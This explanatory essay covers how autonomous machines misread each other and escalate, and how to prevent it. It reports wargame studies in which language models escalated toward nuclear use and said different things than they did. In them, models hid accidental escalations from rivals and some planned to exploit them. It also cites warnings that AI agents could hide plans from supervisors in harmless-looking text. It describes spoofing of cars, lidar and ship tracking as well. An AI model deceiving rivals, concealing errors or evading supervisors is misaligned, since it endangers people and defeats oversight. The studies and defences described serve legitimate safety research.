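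He also proposes that swarms of autonomous drones should not be allowed to fire until they have been hit. If a missile radar locked on to a swarm patrolling a disputed border, the drones could dodge but could not fire until a missile had exploded among them. In his example, the swarm would lose 5 to 10 per cent of its drones. The rule would not apply when people were in danger.

With harmless signals, the rule has an advantage that Leys does not list. If the drones have misread a greeting, the attack they expect never comes, so they never fire. The swarm takes losses from waiting only when the threat is real. Waiting would be too risky for a single expensive aircraft or a warship with 300 people on board.

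### Would AI models let an accident pass?

Human leaders sometimes let an accident pass without escalating. To find out how AI systems would behave in their place, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the early experiments, in which eight copies of the same model each governed a country for 14 simulated days. Every day they could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in three scenarios that opened with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

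All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and most escalated even after the peaceful opening. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023, and much more capable ones have long since replaced them. Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results, so the experiment is better evidence that such loops can form than of how often they would form.

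Wargames with human players have had similar results. In one published in 2020 by RAND, an American research institute, people commanded forces that included many autonomous systems, and the systems' speed contributed to escalation the players had not intended. This was a single game, and it involved no real autonomous weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and examined misreading more directly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Payne scored the actions on a ladder on which 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.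 The models saw only descriptions of the actions in words, not the scores.

The models' forecasts went wrong in different directions:

| Model | Average error of its forecasts, in ladder points | Average error when it expected too little aggression | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 135 | Underestimated rivals by 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 172 | Overestimated rivals by 6 |
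| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 179 | Overestimated rivals by 55 |

Gemini thus leaned towards false alarms and GPT-5.2 towards misses, but both were errors in predicting what a rival would do next. After each turn, the models saw exactly which action the rival had taken, so none of them mistook a friendly move for a hostile one, as Robot B does.

The games did contain the other kind of error, in which the actor slips. Each time a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The model was told about the accident, but its rival saw only the action. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns altogether. Twice they turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

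Contrition should work here, because the side that escalated by accident knows it did. The models were even prompted to consider saying something about the accident. Yet according to Payne, no model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the accident instead, reasoning that it made them look dangerously unpredictable.

The rivals attributed the accidents to bad intentions. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook circumstances. His examples partly support this, but the rivals' suspicion was often reasonable. Above the level of 200 on the ladder, Claude went further than it had announced in at least 60 per cent of its actions, nearly always on purpose, so an unannounced jump was much more likely to be deliberate than accidental. After so many broken announcements,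 rivals might not have believed an admission of error either.

The rules of the game also discouraged forgiveness. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and enough territory won the game. A model that let an accident pass would normally have lost territory. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, and after 268 nuclear-level actions the rival stepped back only a quarter of the time. Because the game rewarded escalation, these results are weak evidence of what the same models would do if restraint were better rewarded. The games were also simulations in which nobody died and no voters or generals had to live with the outcome, and Payne considers 21 games too few for firm statistics.

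What the experiment shows more convincingly is that the same starting position can lead to very different outcomes, depending on who is playing. Three games began with the same dispute over an alliance:

| Players | Highest level reached | Length | Course of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 850 | 16 turns | Fast spiral |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 575 | 19 turns | Moderate spiral |
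| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 turns | No spiral |

This fits the growth condition, because the product depends on both sides. Each pairing played only one game, so chance may explain some of the difference. In the calm game, one copy of GPT-5.2 slowly lost territory throughout and still did not escalate.

Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had found similar differences in an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, run in 2025 and covering nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them, while Google's exploited cooperative partners and punished defectors. In that tournament, the models were responding to real cooperation and real defection. To test misreading, researchers would have to corrupt what one player sees without telling either player, then count how many rounds pass before both cooperate again.

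Such a test would also have to vary the circumstances. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time. When the scenario set a date after which a losing position would become permanent, the model used them in every game.

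## Can someone cause the error on purpose, or hide behind a greeting?

Anyone who would gain from a fight between two machines has a reason to cause the misreading that starts it. They could do this by spoofing, which means forging a signal so that a system misjudges who or what is present. A spoofer can make a harmless machine look hostile or an attacker look friendly.

If both patrol robots retaliate, a saboteur at the boundary between them could start a cycle of attacks by triggering one false alarm in Robot B, without controlling either robot. Each robot's records would then list the other as the attacker, so the owners might never look for a third party.

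### Braking for a projected pedestrian

The best-known experiments of this kind involve cars. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers of hazards. When they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the Tesla braked from 18 to 14 miles per hour. When they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a roadside screen for an eighth of a second, the car stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device issued false warnings about projected signs.

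The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which can detect a flat picture. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and braked on the camera's detection alone. This is the smoke detector principle again, and it can make sense if false alarms happen only by accident. But a person who can trigger the brakes at will can wait until a lorry is close behind, so the average harm from accidental false alarms is a poor guide to the harm from deliberate ones.

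Those tests are six years old and don't show how a current car would react, but researchers have since fooled other sensors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) describes using ordinary mirrors to fool lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. The software assumes that each pulse travels in a straight line. If a pulse bounces off a mirror ten metres away, hits a wall five metres from the mirror and returns the same way, the software places an object 15 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. These phantom obstacles made a test vehicle brake unnecessarily while running Autoware, a complete self-driving software package. The mirrors cost about $60. Windows and wet roads also reflect laser pulses, so phantoms may also appear by accident.

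Comparing two sensors helps only if the spoofer can't fool both. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a test in which the same fake pedestrian appeared in matching camera and lidar data. The recognition model accepted it with a score of 0.59, compared with 0.83 for a real car in the scene. The paper calls 0.59 "exceptionally high", which seems overstated, and the example doesn't show how a car would have responded. Sharper sensors may not help either. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a study of how optical illusions can fool face recognition, argues that higher resolution makes a sensor more vulnerable to a good fake unless it has a specific defence.

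These tricks are hard to patch because the software is doing what its designers trained it to do. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) distinguishes projections from attacks that alter a picture's pixels in ways people can't see. Those alterations exploit a flaw in the model, whereas a projected lane marking works because the model can recognise lane markings. Nassi and colleagues built a countermeasure from four small neural networks that examine an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their own tests it had a true-positive rate of 99.4 per cent and no false positives. It would have to be about as accurate on real roads, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a picture may run them over.

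### Why a phantom is easier to create than a disguise

Some safety features make false alarms easier to cause than misses. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used methods that had worked in laboratories to try to stop four production car models from recognising stop signs and speed-limit signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method.

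One likely reason is that the cars keep a sign in memory from when they detect it until they pass it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the camera every time it could detect the sign, while one who wants to create a phantom has to succeed only once. If the camera checks for a sign five times, and the attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of fooling it each time, creating a phantom works 97 per cent of the time and hiding a sign only 3 per cent.

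Wang and colleagues calculated that the gap could be at least as large as in this example, but on real cars they tested only the hiding attacks. A patrol robot with the same kind of memory would be hard to sneak past but easy to provoke, because a single brief, faked sign of an attack would influence its behaviour for the rest of the encounter.

### Warships that were somewhere else

Ships above a certain size have to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio to avoid collisions. The system, called AIS, has nothing like IFF's coded reply, so a receiver can't tell from the message itself whether it is true. SkyTruth's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021) mentions ships that appeared to be crossing Antarctica or circling in the Utah desert.

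Other false tracks were much more believable. According to The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?*, the data analyst Bjorn Bergman first noticed tracks showing nine Swedish naval vessels on voyages in February 2021 that never took place. He searched for an unusual pattern he had found in their data and saw it in tracks from nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels. He confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven countries. In a radio interview carried by KENW (2021), he said many of the tracks placed Western warships in the contested waters off Crimea, and that somebody had gone to some effort to make them plausible.

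On 19 June 2021, tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching Sevastopol. Euronews (2021) reports that a live webcam showed both ships in port in Odesa, about 300 kilometres away. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* describes a similar false track of an American ship soon afterwards, and says the earlier tracks came within two nautical miles of the Russian naval base.

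Four days after the false approach, HMS Defender actually sailed near Crimea. Russia said it had fired warning shots, which Britain denied. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* says people usually associate this kind of spoofing with Russian electronic warfare, but that the motive is guesswork. The false tracks may have been mischief, or preparation for the real encounter, since they added to the supposed evidence that the ships had hostile intentions. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher quoted by the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab (2021), says such tracks are easy to fake, so the forgery alone doesn't show that a government was responsible.

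None of these accounts describes a ship or weapon acting on a false track. A crew nearby would have seen on its own radar that the sea was empty. The danger is greater for a distant commander, or for software that relies on the broadcasts alone. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* warns that such forgeries could start a conflict or reduce confidence in a system that prevents collisions.

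Leys imagines a more direct provocation, in which someone feeds an autonomous weapon a false alarm so that it fires first. In his example, Hamas puts a targeting radar on the roof of a school, and an Israeli Harpy drone dives into it. The drone would correctly identify a real radar, but Hamas would have chosen the target and the moment when Israel appeared to start the fighting.

### How a forged greeting devalues the real ones

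A spoofer who wants to get close needs to seem harmless. Anderson and Shumailov expect companies to make delivery robots small and cute so that people like them and don't attack them, and they expect assassin robots to be small and cute too.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that software agents could hide secret plans in ordinary conversation that looks harmless, even to a supervisor who reads every word.

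A forged greeting does harm beyond the attack it conceals. Suppose the makers of patrol robots agree on a flashing light as a greeting, and the light doesn't affect Robot B's attack detector. Nine in ten harmless robots give the signal, but only one attacker in 100 copies it. A greeting then divides the odds of an attack by 90. After one alarm from Robot B's detector, the chance of a real threat is about one in 605, and a greeting reduces it to about one in 54,000. If Robot B can only call the guard or do nothing, it should do nothing.

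Now suppose that three-quarters of attackers learn to copy the light. A greeting then divides the odds of a threat by only 1.2, so the chance of a threat after an alarm is about one in 726. That is above the response threshold of one in 1,001, so Robot B should now call the guard, even though Robot A greets as it did before.

With one hostile encounter in 10,000, only about one greeting in 12,000 is fake. A greeting still loses its value because most attackers use it. If attackers greeted more reliably than harmless robots did, a greeting would be slightly suspicious.

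People seem to react to fakes in a similar way. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite research in which people were poor at recognising AI-generated text, images and other media, and often mistook real material for AI-generated. They add that people may misunderstand labels showing where something came from. That research concerns media, not greetings between machines, but it suggests that forgery also harms genuine senders, because their messages may be taken for fakes.

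### Why the law forbids feigned surrender

Soldiers can be killed if they lose the benefit of the doubt. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, which protects people who surrender, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects you or him, while intending to betray that trust. A standard example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire.

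The law bans faking surrender to carry out an attack, but it doesn't ban deception in general. Armies may use camouflage, decoys and false information, and they have traditionally treated using an enemy's passwords as a fair trick. A dummy tank wastes an enemy missile but doesn't make enemy soldiers less willing to accept a surrender. If a few men raise their hands as cover for an attack, however, holding fire becomes dangerous, and frightened soldiers may shoot the next man who genuinely surrenders. The ban therefore protects people on both sides who had no part in the deception.

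The ban is less clear when the enemy is a machine. The Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, records a disagreement about whether perfidy requires deceiving a person. Most of the experts thought deceiving a computer system could be enough.

Article 37 covers only killing, injury and capture, so a soldier who raised his hands to get close to an unmanned sentry gun and then disabled it might not break the rule. Misusing a white flag is forbidden separately. The trick could still make the gun's owners less willing to program future guns to accept surrender.

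### Easy to provoke or easy to approach

Changing a detector's cutoff makes one kind of spoofing harder and the other easier. Suppose Robot B's scores follow the two bell curves described earlier, and that a spoofer can shift a score by one standard deviation. A saboteur uses this to make Robot A look more hostile, and an attacker uses it to look more harmless. The table compares Robot B's original cutoff with the stricter one that flags only one harmless encounter in 1,000:

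| | Original cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless encounters flagged, no spoofing | 6% | 0.1% |
| Harmless encounters flagged after sabotage | 29% | 2% |
| Attackers missed, no disguise | 3% | 36% |
| Attackers missed when disguised | 19% | 74% |

A saboteur who tried a few times would probably set off an alarm with the original cutoff. The stricter cutoff would usually stop him, but it would let three in four disguised attackers through. A designer who knows which kind of spoofer to expect can choose the cutoff accordingly, but spoofers can find out the cutoff and switch methods.

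### Sensing that the surroundings have turned hostile

Anderson and Shumailov propose that a machine should detect when someone is trying to deceive it and switch to a more careful way of operating, much as an animal becomes alert when it senses danger.

They mainly argue that detecting a manipulated input is usually much easier than building a model that classifies it correctly. For instance, some inputs can slow language software down by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Making the software immune to them is hard, but a fixed limit on processing time contains the damage.

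They also describe their own method, the Taboo Trap. Its designers choose certain patterns of activity inside a neural network as taboo and train the network to avoid them on normal inputs. If a taboo pattern appears later, the network has probably received something unlike its training data, and enough of these patterns trigger an alarm. Each copy of the network can have different taboos, so an attacker who gets past one copy can't count on getting past the next. The article gives no error rates for the method, so it supports the idea but doesn't show how well it would work on a street.

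An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. A greeting from a new make of robot might set off the alarm, while a projected stop sign might not, because it looks so much like the signs in the training data. Anderson and Shumailov acknowledge that defining normal behaviour is itself a problem.

The more serious weakness is that someone can trigger the state of alarm on purpose. In what Anderson and Shumailov call "stress jamming", an opponent floods an area with manipulated inputs to force every machine there into its cautious mode. Many such inputs work on more than one model, so the opponent may not need a separate one for each machine. Manipulated inputs may not even be necessary, as Anderson and Shumailov point out that protesters could stop robot vehicles by walking in front of them.

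Cars that only slow down or stop would mostly cause traffic jams. An alarm that made a machine quicker to use force would be far more dangerous. Suppose a saboteur planted a few images that led Robot B's software to raise its estimate of the base rate from one hostile encounter in 10,000 to one in 100. The saboteur could then wait for the detector to mistake a greeting for an attack. The software would calculate a 14 per cent chance of a real threat, enough to justify ramming if the only alternative were to do nothing.

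## What prevents misreadings, and what keeps them harmless?

Better detectors would mistake fewer harmless visitors for threats, but where real threats are rare, most alarms will still be false. Designers also need ways to keep a false alarm from hurting anyone. They can change what information machines exchange, how a machine acts when its reading is uncertain, and who handles an alert. Between hostile armies, the last safeguard is an agreement on how their machines behave when they encounter each other.

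### Teaching a detector about hugs

A violence detector trained on many harmless look-alikes, such as hugs and high fives labelled harmless, can't rely on contact and raised arms to recognise violence, so it has to learn finer differences. Pérez-Hernández, Tabik and colleagues applied this idea to weapons in 2020. They collected pictures of phones, banknotes, purses and bank cards, which people hold much as they hold a pistol or a knife, and trained extra classifiers to tell the objects apart. This produced fewer false alarms than a single detector for all the objects.

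Look-alikes are expensive to film, and nobody can think of them all in advance. Training on them can also increase misses, because a detector that has learned to treat every close embrace as harmless may miss a headlock. As the AIRTLab results showed, some errors remain even after such training, so a developer should report the error rate on look-alikes separately. The test should use people, rooms and cameras that were not used in training. For a patrol robot, it should also include other makers' robots.

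A balanced test set can make a poor detector seem excellent. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 violent and 1,000 harmless half-second segments, and it misses 30 of the violent segments and wrongly flags one of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is 98.45 per cent. But a camera records 7,200 such segments an hour, nearly all of them harmless, so the detector would raise about seven false alarms an hour per camera.

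The number of false alarms per hour of operation is much more useful to a buyer. The lawyer's figure for Baltimore County is about one false positive per camera every two years. To match that, a detector that judged every half-second separately could make only one error in about 137 million segments.

Longer context is one way to get closer to such a rate. If Robot B's software raised an alarm only after flagging three segments in a row, and its errors were independent, its false-alarm rate would fall from 5.86 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. Its sensitivity would fall from 97 to 91 per cent, and each alarm would come a second later. Errors in neighbouring segments probably cluster, so the real improvement would be smaller. A model that interprets several seconds together could do better, because its input could include two people smiling and opening their arms before they touch. Such a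 model needs more computing power, and the operator has to keep more footage of people who have done nothing wrong.

### Letting the detector be unsure

A detector can also have a third output, "unsure", for scores that are too high to ignore and too low to trust. With the bell curves used earlier for Robot B, a designer could clear everything below the original cutoff, flag everything above the stricter one, and mark the rest as unsure. In a million encounters, 100 of them hostile, the results would be:

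| Output | Harmless encounters | Hostile encounters | Chance of a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 941,306 | 3 | 0.0003% |
| Unsure | 57,594 | 33 | 0.06% |
| Threat | 1,000 | 64 | 6% |

Given the costs in the guard example, Robot B should ignore the clearly harmless cases, take a second look at the uncertain ones, and call the guard at once for the threats. A detector with only two outputs would have given the uncertain cases and the threats the same label.

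The third output, "unsure", doesn't make the detector more accurate, and a person or another system still has to deal with nearly 58,000 doubtful cases. If a tired reviewer approves everything, those cases will all be treated as threats. The scores also have to remain accurate in unfamiliar conditions. A detector can assign high confidence to a wrong classification of a robot it has never encountered, and it then won't output "unsure".

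### Messages instead of gestures

Instead of waving, a robot could radio its position, speed and next move to another robot, which would then not have to interpret a gesture. In the San Francisco car park, each reversing Waymo could have used such a message to signal that it had already detected the Waymo behind it, which might have made the company's successive patches unnecessary.

Engineers have written standards for similar messages. The Basic Safety Message, part of an American standard for connected vehicles, gives a vehicle's position, speed, heading and braking status, typically ten times a second. In 2021 MassRobotics, an American robotics organisation, published a standard that lets mobile robots from different makers share their location, speed and direction. These formats define each field, so separately trained machines don't have to infer the meaning of each other's private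 signals.

A standard helps only if both makers adopt it, and a report of a machine's position may not show what it will do next. A robot greeting would need to include the planned movement, such as "I will stop three metres from you and then turn left". Robot B could then check the other robot's movement against that plan. Radio messages can also arrive late or not at all, so the robots still need cameras.

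### What a signature proves

Anyone can transmit a false message, as the forged warship tracks showed. A digital signature makes messages harder to forge. Robot A's maker gives the robot a secret key, and an authority that both makers trust issues a certificate linking the matching public key to Robot A. Robot A uses the secret key to compute a signature for each message, and Robot B uses the public key to check it. The check fails if someone has changed the message or signed it with another key. Including a timestamp, or a random number that Robot B supplies, in the signed message lets Robot B reject old messages that an attacker has recorded and replayed.

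Connected-vehicle systems already use signed messages. A permanent identity would let anyone with a receiver follow a car around a city, so these systems change the cars' certificates frequently. This protects drivers' privacy, but it makes it harder for other cars to link a car to its behavior last week. A patrol robot has less need for privacy and could keep one identity.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the key signed the message. Robot A may have a faulty sensor and report the wrong position. Someone may have stolen the key, or a hacker may have taken control of Robot A and be signing its messages. Robot A's owner may also have ordered an attack. Robot B can use Robot A's identity to find out who owns it and whom to call, but Robot A's behaviour still matters.

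A missing signature is equally easy to misinterpret. As with IFF, the lack of a signature is weak evidence of a threat if the radio link is down or many harmless robots don't use the system, so Robot B should treat a robot without one as unknown.

### Movement that shows where a robot is going

People and older machines can't read radio messages, so robots also need to move in ways that reveal their intentions. Anca Dragan and her colleagues formalised this idea in 2013 in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. They called a movement predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early.

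Making a robot's movement predictable can conflict with making it legible. If a robot is reaching for the left of two neighbouring cups, the predictable movement is a nearly straight line, but for most of the way the hand could be going to either cup. A legible movement curves out to the left first, so an observer can rule out the right cup sooner.

To calculate this, Dragan and colleagues assumed that observers expect robots to move efficiently. For each possible goal, the observer compares the route so far, plus the best way of finishing it, with the best route from the start. The more wasteful the route would be for a given goal, the less likely that goal is:

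P(goal, given the path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−(cost so far + lowest remaining cost − lowest cost from the start))

The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with early moments counting more.

Suppose Robot A starts ten metres in front of Robot B and wants to reach a gate three metres to Robot B's side. Let the cost be distance in metres, and suppose Robot B initially considers itself and the gate equally likely destinations. If Robot A heads straight for the gate, Robot B will give the gate a probability of 54 per cent after three metres. If Robot A instead moves diagonally at 45 degrees for the first three metres, the probability will be 66 per cent, and the whole trip will be about half a metre longer. Moving directly sideways for the first three metres would raise the probability to 71 per cent but make the trip 2.6 metres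 longer, so the smaller detour provides most of the benefit.

In a follow-up study the same year, Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggeration stops helping beyond some point, because observers no longer find it believable that the robot would move that way to reach that goal. In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work with a robot on a shared task. Legible movements led to smoother cooperation than predictable ones, and movements planned only to reach the goal without a collision could harm coordination.

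Newer work has considered what the observer can see. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni showed 300 people videos of robot waiters approaching tables in a restaurant. When a robot's route put the revealing movements where diners with a limited view could see them, those diners correctly guessed its destination for more of the trip. The same routes worked less well for diners elsewhere in the room, so a robot may not be able to make its destination clear to everyone at once.

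These experiments measured whether people could identify a goal, not whether they felt threatened. Another machine may also interpret movement differently from a person. For example, a violence detector might flag a wide, exaggerated curve because it is unusual. Robot A's safest greeting is probably to keep its arm lowered, slow down early and stop out of reach. An attacker can imitate this behaviour, but a robot with a one-metre arm can't hit anyone with it from three metres away.

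### Ask first and keep replies small

Once Robot B suspects an attack, it should start with steps it can undo, such as stopping, backing away or closing a gate. Anything permanent should require much stronger evidence or a person's approval.

Asking is useful if harmless machines answer more reliably than hostile ones. Suppose 95 per cent of harmless robots give a valid answer when Robot B asks their purpose, but only 20 per cent of attackers do. Suppose too that Robot B's second look comes from the same camera and repeats half of its false alarms. The encounter could then go as follows:

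| What Robot B has learned | Chance that Robot A is hostile | What Robot B does |
|---|---|---|
| The detector has raised an alarm | 0.165% | Backs behind its gate and looks again |
| The second look has also raised an alarm | 0.3% | Asks Robot A its purpose |
| Robot A has given a valid answer | 0.06% | Lets it pass |
| Robot A has not answered | 4.6% | Calls the guard |

In the original version, the raised arm could lead straight to a collision. In this version, the neighbour asks a question first, and Robot A's answer usually clears up the misreading. If Robot A's radio is broken, the neighbour calls out a guard over a false alarm.

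After two alarms, calling the guard every time would cost about £50 on average. Asking first would reduce this to about £33, nearly all of it from attackers who gave a valid answer. If half of all attackers could do so, Robot B should call the guard whatever the answer, and asking would achieve nothing. The value of asking therefore depends on how well a signature or other check stops attackers from giving a valid answer.

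If a software fault makes Robot B ram Robot A anyway, limiting the force of replies can keep the exchange from escalating. Suppose both robots may answer with at most half the force they perceive, and each overestimates every blow by 10 per cent. Each reply then has at most 55 per cent of the force of the blow before it. If B's first blow is 100 newtons, its next two are at most about 30 and 9 newtons.

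A limit can work even if only one side has it. If only Robot B follows this rule, the exchange still dies down as long as Robot A replies with less than about 1.8 times the force it received. Ignoring some perceived blows, as generous tit-for-tat does, would end many exchanges sooner.

The robots should also limit how often they strike. Two machines that each strike back within a tenth of a second could trade 20 blows in two seconds. If each had to wait 30 seconds before striking back, the same exchange would take about ten minutes, which would give a supervisor time to stop it.

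Finally, each robot could count the exchanges, stop using force after two, and wait for a person. Engineers call such an automatic stop a circuit breaker. It would end loops in which every reply looks reasonable, but an attacker who knew the limit could provoke the robot until it stopped using force. The breaker should therefore disable only ramming, so the robot can still retreat, close the gate and call for help.

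All these safeguards can fail together if they rely on the same mistaken input. If Robot B's camera falsely detects a blow, for example, the software may use that blow to justify a reply, estimate its force and start the count. Ideally, a bump sensor should confirm a blow before the robot replies to it.

### One owner for each alert

When an alarm reaches people, one of them should be responsible for deciding whether it is real. Nobody else should start a drastic response unless that person confirms the alarm or fails to respond in time. The Kenwood cancellation came too late to control what the other recipients did, so the software should hold back the wider notification until the responsible person has decided.

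A single owner can be away from the screen during a real attack. Suppose owners fail to answer one alert in 50 within 20 seconds. If the alert then passes automatically to a deputy who is equally reliable and whose failures are independent of the owner's, both will miss only one alert in 2,500. But the deputy receives the alert 20 seconds late, a delay longer than the whole Nashville shooting. An organisation that can't accept this delay could alert both people at once, but it would then need a rule for when they disagree.

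A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert. The software should replace the original image with a cancellation notice, because someone who is sent a second message may still open the first one later. It should also ask recipients to confirm that they have seen the notice. Air traffic control uses a similar check, called readback, in which pilots repeat an instruction so that the controller can notice a mistake. Anyone who has phoned the police about the alert must phone them again.

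Anyone who passes on an alarm should also pass on any doubts about it. It takes only a few seconds to say, "The software flagged an object, and one reviewer thinks it is a crisp packet."

No published trials seem to measure how much these procedures reduce needless armed responses. Operators could at least measure how accurate their reviewers are. Airport security systems insert fictional weapons into X-ray images to check whether screeners notice them. A gun-detection company could show its reviewers pictures of crisp packets and clarinets to check whether they dismiss them, provided the test alerts never reach the police.

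### The US rules for autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09, an American military policy on weapons first issued in 2012, is aimed directly at mistaken attacks. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its aim of reducing the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The causes it lists include human error, poor communications and coding mistakes, all of which resemble problems in the air-defence cases.

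The current public version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* dates from 2023. According to Breaking Defense, that revision added a flowchart for approving weapons and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). It does not ban autonomous weapons or specify how much judgement is appropriate.

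CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also directs agencies to speed up adoption and remove unnecessary barriers. The deadline passed in early September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

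CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile. If that software labels a friendly jet as a missile and a person then fires, a review of only the fired weapon might never examine the software where the mistake began.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill with more specific rules. It would require human supervision, a way to intervene in or terminate an operation, and fail-safes that allow manual control. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help it spot a recurring misreading before anyone was killed. But War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs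 to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and that it had not advanced when Congress adjourned before the November elections.

Written policy also needs people to carry it out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody can calculate a weapon's false-alarm rate in the field. The Pentagon office that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

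Meanwhile, the pressure to move quickly is growing. A Pentagon memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

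Before the conference, the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, though not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The harder problem is reaching consensus, because any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) complain that some states have used the consensus rule to prevent progress.

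The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. A ban on targeting people would remove the need for autonomous weapons to recognise surrender. But a weapon aimed at aircraft could still mistake an airliner for a fighter, so the remaining weapons would need limits on where and how long they operate. A weapons treaty also would not apply to patrol robots or school cameras.

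### An Incidents at Sea agreement for machines

Autonomous weapons may create a problem much like one that rival navies had in the 1960s, when American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed each other closely, blocked each other's path and staged mock attacks. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. Each such encounter gave a captain reason to think an attack had begun.

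In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It required ships to keep well clear of each other, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Pilots had to approach with great caution. The two navies also reported incidents to each other and met every year to discuss them.

The agreement reduced the number of harmless manoeuvres that looked like attacks and gave officers a quick way to explain the rest. It did not require either side to trust the other's intentions or count its weapons. Dangerous incidents became less frequent afterwards, although relations were also improving at the time. Rules of this kind can prevent misunderstandings but not deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right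 to sail there.

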